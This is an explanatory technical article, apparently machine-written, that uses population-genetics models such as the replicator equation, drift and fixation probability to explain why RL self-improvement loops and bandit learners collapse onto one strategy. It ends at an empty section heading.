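# Why evaluator-driven self-improvement loops collapse onto a single strategy

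## Self-improvement loops and the mathematics of selection

In a self-improvement loop, a computer system learns from its own scored attempts at a task. The system produces a batch of attempts, an automatic evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely in the next batch. The evaluator can be an answer key, a software test suite, a second model acting as judge, a majority vote or an opponent in a game. Developers use such loops to train language models in mathematics and programming, to search for better programs and to train agents that compete with one another.

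Early batches in these loops contain many ways of doing the task, while later batches often repeat a single way with small differences in wording. A *strategy* is a group of attempts that use the same method, and *strategy collapse* is the concentration of nearly all probability on one strategy. Collapse can do harm because the remaining strategy is often only one of several equally good ones, or fails on problems that a lost strategy could solve.

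Population genetics has described this kind of narrowing mathematically since Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s on the fate of new genes. It separates four influences on the mix of types in a population: selection, chance, mutation, and the effect of how common a type is on its success. All four have counterparts in a learning loop.

### The loop as a population

One round of the loop has four steps.

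1. Generate: the learner draws a batch of attempts from its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its outputs.
2. Score: the evaluator gives each attempt a number, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Update: the learner changes its policy so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. Repeat: the next round starts from the changed policy.

The fourth step makes small advantages compound. The loop resembles natural selection, and its terms translate into biological ones as follows.

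| In the loop | In a population |
|---|---|
| Probability of a strategy under the policy | Its share of the population |
| Average score of the strategy | Its fitness |
| Batch of sampled attempts | A finite population |
| Exploration: whatever keeps producing other strategies | Mutation |

For some update rules the translation is exact. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses a loop that draws several outputs from a model, picks one with a probability that increases with its reward r, and retrains the model on the picks. If the retraining reproduces the picks perfectly and the pool of candidates is large, each output's new probability is its old probability times e^r, divided by the average of e^r over all outputs. This is the standard equation of selection, with e^r as the fitness. The equation only approximates other rules. Ordinary gradient steps on a network's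 logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) do not produce it, and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses it as an explicit idealisation because it is easy to solve.

### Selection

The equation in question is the *replicator equation*. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived it from the plainest possible assumption, exponential growth. Suppose that the number of individuals using strategy i grows at the rate fᵢ, its fitness. Write xᵢ for the strategy's share of the whole population and φ for the average fitness, which is the sum of xⱼfⱼ over all strategies. Differentiating the share then gives

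dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ).

A strategy that does better than average gains share, one that does worse loses it, and both changes are proportional to the share the strategy already has. When time runs in separate rounds, and fᵢ stands for the factor by which a strategy multiplies per round, the rule is simpler still:

new xᵢ = xᵢ fᵢ / φ.

The derivation does not require genes. Taylor and Jonker allowed from the start that fitter individuals may leave more offspring or that individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well.

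Suppose strategy A has fitness 1.1, strategy B has fitness 1.0, and A starts with 1% of the population. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, because the average fitness φ cancels when one share is divided by the other. For A to reach 99%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes 97 rounds. A has only 2.6% after ten rounds and needs 49 to pass one half. B's share then falls to 1% in about as many rounds as A took to rise from 1% to one half. If A's advantage were 1% instead of 10%, the whole change would take 924 rounds. With constant fitness values, the fittest type takes over and all others die out, however small the gap. *Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models of tumours, calls this result by its usual name, survival of the fittest.

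If two strategies have exactly the same fitness, the replicator equation does not change their relative proportions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves the matching result for loops that filter a model's outputs and retrain on what remains. Such a loop stops changing if and only if all the remaining outputs have the same reward, however many there are. When an evaluator only marks answers right or wrong, two methods that always reach the right answer tie exactly. Selection can therefore explain why a loop drops bad or slightly less reliable methods, but not why it drops one of two equally fit methods.

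### Chance

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which a strategy's share changes exactly according to its fitness. A learner trains on only a finite batch. If a strategy has 1% of the probability and the batch holds 100 attempts, the strategy is absent from the batch 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A learner refitted only to such a batch will never produce the strategy again.

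In genetics, *drift* means changes in a variant's share of a population that come only from random sampling. In the classic Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of fixed size N from the previous one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that a text model that records only word frequencies exactly follows the Wright–Fisher process when it is repeatedly refitted to its own output. A word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but the rarest words are the most likely to vanish, and words that vanish do not come back.

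The loop loses diversity even when no strategy is better than any other. Two attempts in the new batch descend from the same one of the N attempts in the old batch with probability 1/N, so the chance that two random attempts use different strategies is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round. That chance halves in about 69 rounds when N = 100, and in just over five when N = 8.

Real networks copy less faithfully. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright–Fisher prediction and describes their behavior as drift plus a measurable bias. Its two sequence generators assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift alone predicts, but they also retained spurious items that were not in the original data. Drift gives a baseline for such systems, but the bias has to be measured for each one.

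When selection and chance act together, the natural quantity to calculate is a strategy's *fixation probability*, the chance that it eventually takes over. A strategy reaches *fixation* when it has the whole population, or nearly all of a policy's probability. The simplest setting for the calculation is the Moran process, which Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026) describe in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*. At each step, one of the population's N members reproduces, with a probability proportional to its reproductive rate, and its copy replaces another member picked at random. This repeats until all members are of one type.

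Let a single newcomer have reproductive rate r, against 1 for everyone else. Whenever the number of newcomers changes, it is r times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one, whatever the current number. The problem is thus the old one of a gambler who plays a slightly favourable game with one coin in hand, and who stops only when ruined or in possession of the whole bank. The chance of winning the bank is

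(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

For r = 1.1 and N = 100 this comes to about 9%, so a newcomer that is 10% better than every rival still dies out about ten times in eleven. An equally good newcomer, with r = 1, takes over with probability 1/N, or 1%. Under the replicator equation, a strategy with the same 10% advantage and the same 1% starting share was certain to take over in 97 rounds. But in a population of 100, a 1% share is a single copy, which is easily lost.

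A better strategy faces nearly all its risk of dying out while it has few copies. If it starts with i copies, the numerator in the gambler's formula becomes 1 − 1/r^i, so a strategy with r = 1.1 wins 61% of the time from ten copies and 91% of the time from 25. Selection also separates better strategies from worse ones less reliably in small populations. In a population of ten, a newcomer takes over 15% of the time if r = 1.1, 10% if r = 1 and 6% if r = 0.9. In a population of 100, the chance for the newcomer with r = 0.9 falls to about three in a million.

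Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, reached a more general formula by treating the share as a continuous quantity that selection pushes and chance jostles. For a gene with a constant advantage s and a starting share p, in a population of N individuals who each carry two copies of every gene, the fixation probability is

(1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

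A new gene starts as one copy among 2N. If it is neutral, its chance of spreading to the whole population is 1/(2N). If it has a small advantage s and the population is large, the chance is about 2s. For s = 0.1, the more exact formula 1 − e^(−2s) gives 18%, twice the figure from the Moran process. The figures differ because chance has a larger effect per generation in the Moran process, where births and deaths happen one at a time. Moran's 1958 paper introducing the process found that a population loses its variety twice as fast this way as in Wright's model, where the whole generation is replaced at once. A learning loop is closer to Wright's model if it retrains a model on a complete fresh batch, and closer to Moran's if it keeps an archive in which one new program replaces one old program.

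In both formulas, the product of population size and advantage determines whether selection or chance dominates, and the transition occurs where the advantage is roughly 1/N. With N = 100, a newcomer that is 1% better fixes 1.6% of the time in the Moran process, only slightly more often than a neutral one.

Kimura also let a gene's advantage vary at random from generation to generation. Similar variation occurs in a learning loop when one round's problems happen to suit a different method. In one of his examples, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance and the gene starts at a frequency of 1%. Its chance of taking over is then about 3%, even in a very large population. Similarly, larger batches in a learning loop reduce the effect of sampling luck, but not of luck that affects every copy of a strategy at once.

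### Mutation

Selection and drift can only remove strategies. Nowak and Sigmund (2004) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Biological Games* that the replicator equation contains neither drift nor mutation, and that a strategy missing at the start stays missing. *Mutation* is any process that keeps producing strategies other than the current favourite. In a learner, it may be random sampling from the policy, a bonus for unpredictable output or random edits to a program.

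To include it, let qⱼᵢ be the probability that a copy of strategy j turns out as strategy i. The *replicator-mutator equation*, in the notation of *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, is

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − φ xᵢ.

The sum covers all copying that produces strategy i, whether faithful copying of i or faulty copying of another strategy. The last term keeps the shares adding up to one. If all copying is faithful, the equation reduces to the replicator equation. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* derives an equation of this type from births and deaths in a population of finite size N, with chance fluctuations around it that shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

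Such a system can settle into a steady mix of strategies instead of a single winner. In this *selection-mutation balance*, mutation restores the worse strategy as fast as selection removes it. Suppose the best strategy has a fitness of 1, the worse one has a fitness of 1 − s, and a fraction μ of the best strategy's copies turn into the worse one. The best strategy's share holds steady when its faithful copies, 1 − μ, match the average fitness. If the worse strategy's share is q, the average fitness is 1 − sq, so q = μ/s. With a disadvantage of s = 0.1, the worse strategy persists at 1% when the mutation rate is 0.001 and at 10% when it is 0.01.

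The calculation also shows that exploration becomes destructive when μ reaches s. At that point the worse strategy's share reaches 100%, and the best strategy is lost even though it is still the fittest. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this *error threshold* in 1971, in work on the first self-copying molecules. The threshold limits how long a strategy can be. If a strategy has L steps, and each step goes wrong with probability u, a copy is intact with probability (1 − u)^L. A strategy 1.1 times as fit as its competitors survives only while 1.1 × (1 − u)^L stays above 1. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that allows at most 95 steps. This limit is too strict for a language model, which can change many words of a solution without changing the method. Even so, long strategies may be lost at a level of randomness that short ones survive.

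The threshold is sharp only if lost strategies rarely come back. Suppose each strategy mutates into the other at a rate of 0.1, and the worse one has a disadvantage of 0.1. The better strategy then keeps 60% of the population, whereas the one-way calculation predicts its extinction. Eigen's molecules were not protected in this way, because almost none of the vast number of possible changes to a damaged sequence repair it.

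The steady 1% describes a very large population. A small one can have the same average but a quite different history. Take a Moran population of 100 in which one birth in 10,000 produces a new, equally good strategy. On average, the new strategy either vanishes or takes over within about 500 births. The population is therefore uniform about 95% of the time, and occasionally a new strategy replaces the old one. Many theorists simplify their models on this basis. For example, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* assumes mutation so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once. If one birth in 100 is a mutation, new strategies arrive faster than they vanish or take over, so several are present most of the time.

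With any mutation, no strategy stays fixed forever, so the usual measure of success is the population's average composition over a long run, as in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Such an average can mislead for learning loops, because two equally good strategies may each average half of the probability across many training runs even though every run has collapsed onto one of them.

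### Rewards that depend on popularity

So far each strategy has had a fixed fitness. A *frequency-dependent reward* instead changes with how common the strategy is. Under negative frequency dependence, the reward falls as the strategy spreads, and under positive frequency dependence, it rises.

If strategy B has a constant fitness of 1 and A's fitness is 1.1 minus 0.2 times A's share of the population, A beats B when it is rare and loses to B when it is common, so the population moves towards an even split. If A's fitness is instead 0.9 plus 0.2 times its share, an even split is still a point of balance, but any small deviation from it grows. A takes over if it starts above one half and disappears if it starts below. Nowak and Sigmund call these two outcomes coexistence and bistability. They add dominance, where one strategy wins from any starting mix, and neutrality, where shares change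 only by random drift.

Positive frequency dependence can also make a loop collapse onto one of several equally good outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users who choose among a system's outputs and whose tastes adapt to what the system shows them. When the system trains only on the outputs users choose, any single output can become the only one the model produces, with users' preferences adapted to match it. If an output starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the preferences, the probability of all other outputs shrinks geometrically. The output that takes over need not have been the best by any standard that existed at the start.

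Negative frequency dependence protects variety less reliably than the even split suggests. Taylor and Jonker gave an example with three strategies in which a mixed population is stable in continuous time but not in discrete generations, because each step overshoots the balance point. A learner that makes large updates could overshoot in the same way. Whether variety survives also depends on population structure. Nowak and Sigmund describe three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. When experimenters mixed them in a flask and repeatedly seeded new flasks from the mixture, only one strain survived. All three persisted on the surface of a plate, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours and the experimenters preserved the arrangement at each transfer.

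### The loop in language-model training

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is a self-improvement loop for tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution to a problem, and the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. The reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer, so two correct methods differ in fitness only if one succeeds more often.

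*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is an RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes how the model writes a group of G answers and each answer receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A limit removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one step. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Subtracting the group average mirrors the term fᵢ − φ in the replicator equation, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO with an error-free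 checker amounts to replicator-type selection, moving probability from below-average kinds of answer to above-average ones. The group is also a small population, so a correct method with 1% of the probability is absent from about 92% of groups of eight.

Many versions of GRPO subtract a *KL penalty* from the training objective. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π ln(π/π₀) over all outputs, where π is an output's current probability and π₀ its probability under the reference model. In the algorithm that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses, each round's policy depends on the previous policy's success rate and, through this penalty, on the reference model. The penalty acts a little like mutation, since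 it pulls probability back towards outputs that training has suppressed, but it doesn't help strategies that the reference model hardly ever used.

*Entropy* measures how evenly probability is spread. It is the sum of −p ln p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. It equals 0.69 for two outcomes at 50% each, 0.06 for a split of 99% to 1%, and zero for certainty. Engineers usually compute it over *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes. A model can have high token entropy while using one method in many different wordings, so entropy over strategies has to be measured separately, and that requires a way to recognise a strategy.

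*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that cannot predict which method a problem needs, and so picks one at random each time, solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.9% within ten. A's average score is higher, so selection favours A. Once the model uses only A, its first-attempt score has risen from 50% to 60%, but its score over ten attempts has fallen from 99.9% to 60%.

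## A two-armed bandit: how a learner locks on to one option

A multi-armed bandit is about the smallest learning problem in which a loop can collapse. The learner has a fixed set of arms, pulls one at a time, and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Each arm is a strategy, so strategies are trivial to tell apart, and the payout is the evaluator. The problem is simple enough that we can compare the population-genetics account with exact results.

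### Two kinds of gradient

Let the learner keep a score θᵢ for each arm and pull arm i with the *softmax* probability pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ. Differentiating this formula shows how any change in the scores moves the shares:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dθⱼ/dt).

Let rᵢ be the average reward of arm i, and let r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ be the average reward under the current policy. Gradient methods move the scores in the direction that raises r̄ fastest. That direction depends on how we measure the size of a move, and two measures are common.

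The *natural policy gradient* measures a move by how much it changes the probabilities. For a softmax learner, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the resulting rule as dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ, so each score simply grows at the rate of its arm's reward. Substituting this into the formula above gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄),

which is the replicator equation with reward as fitness.

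The ordinary gradient measures a move by how much it changes the scores. The derivative of r̄ with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), and substituting that gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) − Σⱼ pⱼ² (rⱼ − r̄)].

The extra factor pᵢ inside the bracket favours arms that are already common. If two arms' rewards differ by Δ and the better arm has share p, its share grows at rate Δp(1 − p) under the natural gradient and 2Δp²(1 − p)² under the ordinary one. At a share of 1%, growth is about fifty times slower under the ordinary gradient.

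With three arms, the best arm's share can even fall. Suppose the arms pay 1, 0.9 and 0 and have shares of 1%, 69% and 30%. The average reward is 0.63, so the replicator equation increases the best arm's share. The ordinary gradient reduces that share, because the score of the 0.9 arm rises about fifty times as fast. The decline is temporary, since Mei and colleagues cite a proof that the ordinary rule with exact gradients eventually reaches the best arm, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks like 1/t. But the bound on that shortfall contains 1/c², where c is the lowest share the best arm ever has.

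The ordinary gradient also breaks ties, which the replicator equation does not. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 and start with shares of 30% and 20%, while a third gives no reward and starts with 50%. Under the ordinary gradient, the split between the two good arms goes from 60–40 to 83–17 by the time the third arm has fallen to 1%, and to 93–7 by the time it has fallen to 0.1%. In the limit, the arm that started ahead has a share of 100%. *Small steps no more* (2025) notes that, with exact gradients, the set of starting points that don't lead to a single arm has measure zero. This kind of collapse can therefore happen without any randomness from sampling, as long as one tied arm has a small initial lead and there is a worse arm to displace. If the two tied arms are the only ones, the exact gradient is zero and their shares don't change.

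### Reward-inaction with real steps

The link between trial-and-error learning and the replicator equation is older than its use with softmax policies. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved it for a rule proposed by the economist John Cross in 1973. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) summarise the argument in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after a reward of r, the learner moves a fraction r of every other arm's probability to the arm it has just pulled. Averaged over which arm it pulls, the change in pᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). If the steps become very small and very numerous, the randomness averages out and the learner follows the replicator equation. In the abstract of their working paper, Börgers and Sarin say that this limit holds under certain conditions, and that otherwise the learner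 is also affected by "probability matching", the habit of choosing options in proportion to how often they succeed.

Real learners take steps of finite size, so chance affects the outcome. One example is the *linear reward-inaction* rule, under which the learner pulls arm A with probability x and arm B otherwise. If the pulled arm gives a reward, that arm gains a fraction γ (the step size) of the other arm's probability. If it gives no reward, the probabilities stay the same. With γ = 0.1 and x = 0.5, a reward from A raises x to 0.55 and a reward from B lowers it to 0.45.

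Let A pay with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. The average change in x per pull is 0.1γx(1 − x), which is again the replicator equation. The variance of the change is γ²x(1 − x) times a factor that lies between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on x. Two approximations now make the problem easy: fix that factor at 0.55, and treat x as a continuous quantity that diffuses. The chance that A takes over from an even start is then

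1 / (1 + e^(−k)), with k = 0.1 / (0.55γ).

| Step size γ | Chance that the better arm wins (approximate) | Pulls for the average path to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 460 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 4,600 |

This is Kimura's formula from the previous section with a starting share of one half. The two formulas match if the number of gene copies, 2N, equals 1/γ and the selective advantage is A's relative lead, 0.1/0.55 or about 18%. A learner with a step size of 0.1 therefore behaves like a population of only ten gene copies, and more pulls add generations without making the population larger.

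The approximation is better than one might expect at such large steps. For a suitable constant b, the quantity e^(−bx) never rises on average from one pull to the next, and for a slightly larger b it never falls on average. Comparing its starting value with its possible final values in each case puts the true probability between 64% and 65% for a step of 0.3, and between 85% and 87% for a step of 0.1.

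In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (2004), Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès proved that with any constant step, the rule settles on a single arm, and that it has a positive chance of settling on the worse one whenever that arm sometimes gives a reward. This chance goes to zero as the step shrinks. For a step of 0.01, their bound guarantees at least an 88% chance of settling on the better arm, which is much weaker than the approximation's estimate of about one failure in 80 million runs.

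Shrinking the step over time can remove the risk of locking on to the worse arm. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that the better and worse arms pay. If the step at pull n is C/(n + C), the learner always finds the better arm when C is at most 1/p_B, but can fail when C is larger. Setting C = 1 is therefore safe for every bandit, but learning can be extremely slow. According to *How fast is the bandit?*, the share left on the worse arm then falls like n^(−(p_A − p_B)). For arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, this is n^(−0.1), so cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes ten billion times as many pulls.

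### Choosing the wrong arm forever

The natural gradient has the same weakness when it works from samples. The learner gets a reward only for the arm it pulled, so it divides that reward by the arm's probability. This keeps the average update correct, but individual updates can be huge. Suppose an arm with a 1% probability gives a reward of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. A single pull adds 5 to the arm's score and, with two arms, raises its probability to 60%. The learner will then pull that arm often, and every further reward raises its probability again.

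Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this on a bandit whose arms always give rewards of 1 and 0. Their learner subtracted a *baseline* from each reward before updating. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average gradient, and engineers normally choose one to reduce noise. Here the baseline was −1, so the learner updated as if the rewards were 2 and 1. Because both are positive, any arm it pulled became more likely. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5% got stuck on the worse arm at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Chung and colleagues proved that the chance of pulling the worse arm forever is greater than zero.

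A learner can pull one arm forever, even if the other always has some probability, when that probability shrinks fast enough. Suppose the better arm's chance is 1/2 on the first pull and halves after every pull that misses it. The chance of missing it every time is the product of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which is about 29%. If its chance instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of missing it n times in a row is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, so the learner is certain to try the arm eventually.

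Mei and colleagues turned this into a general test. They force an algorithm to pull the same arm at every step and measure how fast the total probability of the other arms falls. If it falls like 1/t^α, α is the algorithm's *committal rate* for that arm. A learner can be sure of finding the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The natural gradient fails the test because each pull adds at least a fixed amount to the score, so the other arms' probability falls exponentially. Wherever it starts, it has some chance of settling on any of the arms. The ordinary gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Under linear reward-inaction with a constant step, the other arm's probability also falls exponentially, because every payout multiplies it by 1 − γ. With steps of C/(n + C), the committal rate for the worse arm is C × p_B, so the limit that Lamberton and colleagues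 found, C ≤ 1/p_B, is equivalent to a committal rate of at most 1.

The theorem assumes that each arm gives a fixed positive reward, so the learner can fail even though it learns an arm's exact value from a single pull. Averaging repeated rewards from one arm would not help, because the error comes from which arms the learner samples.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because a learner that never updates has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. Caution can also limit how fast a learner converges. Mei and colleagues proved that if an algorithm commits as readily to some worse arm as to the best one, either it finds the best arm with certainty but no faster than 1/t, or it can converge faster but will sometimes end on a wrong arm.

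Knowing more about the rewards can keep the learner from locking on to the wrong arm. If the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, the best arm gains probability at every step, whichever arm the learner pulls. Chung and colleagues used such a baseline on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimised noise could trap the learner on the second-best arm, while a noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 always led to the best one. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing where the top two rewards lie, which is much of what the learner has to learn. Mei and colleagues also consider running several fast learners independently and keeping the best. If each run fails 22% of the time, three runs all fail about 1% of the time.

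### Why the ordinary gradient gets out

*Small steps no more* proves that a learner following the ordinary gradient, estimated from samples, reaches the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Earlier proofs had required tiny or shrinking steps. The result allows noisy rewards within fixed limits and assumes that no two arms have the same average reward.

The proof works by contradiction, in three steps.

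1. If the learner pulls an arm only finitely often, that arm's score stays finite. Its score also moves a little when the learner pulls other arms, but only in proportion to the arm's own probability, and those probabilities must have a finite sum if the pulls ever stop.
2. The learner cannot end up pulling just one arm. When it pulls arm i, the score changes by the learning rate times the reward times 1 − pᵢ. If all the other arms dropped out, the sum of those 1 − pᵢ terms would be finite, so every score would be finite. But then every arm would keep some minimum probability, and the learner would pull all of them again and again.
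3. At least two arms therefore stay in play forever. Among those, the worst pays less than the policy's average, so in the long run its score cannot keep rising. If the best arm had dropped out, its score would be finite too, and the worst surviving arm could not have become overwhelmingly more likely than the best. That contradicts the assumption that one stays in play and the other does not. So the best arm stays in play, and the same reasoning then eliminates the others from the worst upwards.

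This doesn't conflict with the failures described above, because the algorithms differ in the factor 1 − pᵢ. As an arm's probability approaches 1, that factor shrinks the ordinary gradient's updates towards zero. The natural gradient lacks the factor, so its updates don't shrink in this way. In expectation, the natural gradient looks better because it follows the replicator equation and quickly promotes a rare good arm, which helps it leave a bad policy. When it learns from samples, however, the same speed can also trap it in a bad policy.

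The guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many pulls and doesn't bound how many pulls convergence takes. *Small steps no more* includes a simulation of four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 and three of the ten at a rate of 1,000 were still far from the best reward. In those runs, the policy had almost all its probability on a worse arm.

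The two-arm formula shows how long such a wait can be. Suppose the better arm has a share of one in a million, the gap in reward is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1. With exact gradients, the ordinary rule needs about five million steps to bring that arm to one half, while the replicator equation needs 138. A learner working from samples must also wait a million pulls, on average, before it first tries the arm. In a training run of ordinary length, the collapse would be permanent for practical purposes.

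### Arms that are equally good

The proof for the ordinary gradient leaves ties open, but Lamberton and colleagues settled the question for linear reward-inaction. If both arms give rewards equally often and the step is constant, one arm still takes over, and each arm's chance of winning equals its starting share, as with a neutral gene. Each pull multiplies the expected value of x(1 − x) by 1 − pγ², where x is one arm's share, p is the arms' common chance of giving a reward, and γ is the step. With p = 0.5, this expected value halves after about 140 pulls if the step is 0.1, and after nearly 14,000 if the step is 0.01.

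Computer scientists have measured the same drift in *estimation-of-distribution algorithms*. These search for a good string of bits by adjusting how often they write a 1 at each position. One of the simplest, the compact genetic algorithm, draws two strings in each round and compares their scores. At each position where the strings differ, it moves that position's frequency of 1s by 1/K towards the better string's bit.

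Suppose that one bit has no effect on the score. Which of its values appears in the better string then depends on the other bits, but the algorithm still adjusts its frequency as if it had contributed. The frequency takes a random walk in steps of 1/K until it reaches 0 or 1, after which the algorithm always writes the same value. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, proved that the expected time to reach 0 or 1 grows in proportion to K² and is at most 4K² rounds. For a starting frequency of 1/2, a diffusion approximation gives 0.69K² rounds, or about 7,000 when K = 100.

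Halving the step therefore makes neutral variety last four times as long. Selection slows down much less, because the time it needs grows only in proportion to K. A smaller step thus reduces drift but slows the search. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Doerr and Dufay, 2022) derives one drift bound that covers four of these algorithms and depends only on the weights that the update gives to the sampled strings. The time for a neutral frequency to leave the middle range is at most proportional to one over the sum of the squares of these weights. Spreading the same total weight over more samples slows drift in the same way as enlarging a population.

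Many of these algorithms also keep every frequency between 1/D and 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of bits. A frequency can still drift to the edge of that range, but the algorithm still occasionally generates the rare value, so the frequency can recover if the bit later matters.

### Exploration as mutation, and its price

Limits of this kind act as mutation, and bandit algorithms use several versions of them. The loss they cause is usually measured by *regret*, the total reward given up compared with always pulling the best arm.

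*Epsilon-greedy* pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best record so far. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the worse arm still gets 5% of the pulls after the learner has identified the better one. If the arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner loses an average of 0.005 per pull, or 5,000 over a million pulls, for as long as it runs. The worse arm's share is ε/2 however bad it is, because the exploratory pulls don't depend on the scores, whereas the worse strategy's share in the previous section's selection-mutation balance depended on how bad it was.

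Forced exploration can also fix the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues drew the learner's samples from a distribution separate from its policy and corrected the updates for the difference. They proved that the learned policy converges in probability to the best arm if every arm's chance of being pulled stays above a minimum, which may shrink over time but more slowly than 1/√t. If the minimum shrinks as t^(−0.4), the worse arm receives about 6,600 forced pulls in the first million, which reduces total reward by about 660. The learned policy can then become arbitrarily narrow, because the learner no longer relies on it to find alternatives.

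*Boltzmann exploration* draws each arm with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the learner's estimate of the arm's reward and τ is a temperature. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a model of such a learner, with learning rate α, that splits into selection and mutation:

dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ (fᵢ − φ) − α xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ).

The first part is the replicator equation. The second part raises the shares of rare arms, more strongly the rarer they are, and lowers the shares of common ones. The two balance when each share is proportional to e^(fᵢ/τ). With τ = 0.1, arms with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 settle at shares of 73% and 27%. This loses 0.027 in reward per pull, over five times as much as epsilon-greedy loses. Two equal arms return to an even split after any disturbance.

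Under all these rules, the learner explores without regard to how much it already knows. Under an *upper confidence bound* rule, it adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is commonly √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm and t is the total number of pulls. After 10,000 pulls, an arm pulled 100 times has a bonus of 0.43, while the other arm, pulled 9,900 times, has a bonus of 0.04. The learner therefore tries the neglected arm again unless its average is nearly 0.4 lower. The bonus acts like a reward for rarity, so it also keeps equal arms in use. In *Thompson sampling*, the learner instead draws a random value for each arm from the range that is plausible given the data so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets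 the highest draw. This happens less often as evidence against the arm accumulates, so the mutation rate falls by itself.

When each pull either pays a fixed amount or nothing, both methods keep regret growing only logarithmically with the number of pulls. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no method that works well on every such bandit can do better than logarithmic growth. For arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, their limit is roughly 680 pulls of the worse arm in a million, a loss of about 68 payouts. Some exploration is therefore unavoidable, but epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 loses over seventy times this minimum.

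Regret also measures the reward a learner loses by keeping a second arm in use. The average loss per pull is that arm's share of the pulls times its shortfall in mean reward. This loss is zero when the arms are equally good, so a learner that drifts onto one of two tied arms gains no reward by doing so.

The methods that take the least computation need a record for every arm. A language model has too many possible outputs to keep a record of each, and a method it has never produced would not be in the record at all. *Small steps no more* points out that the gradient rule works with large neural networks because it needs neither exploration bonuses nor a model of what is consistent with the data.

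## A small language model trained on three solution formats

A language model's solutions aren't labelled by strategy, so counting how often it uses each one is harder than counting how often a bandit learner pulls each arm. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on worked solutions in three formats that can be distinguished by text search. This let them track each format's share of the output and its success rate, the two inputs to the replicator equation.

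### Three formats with visible marks

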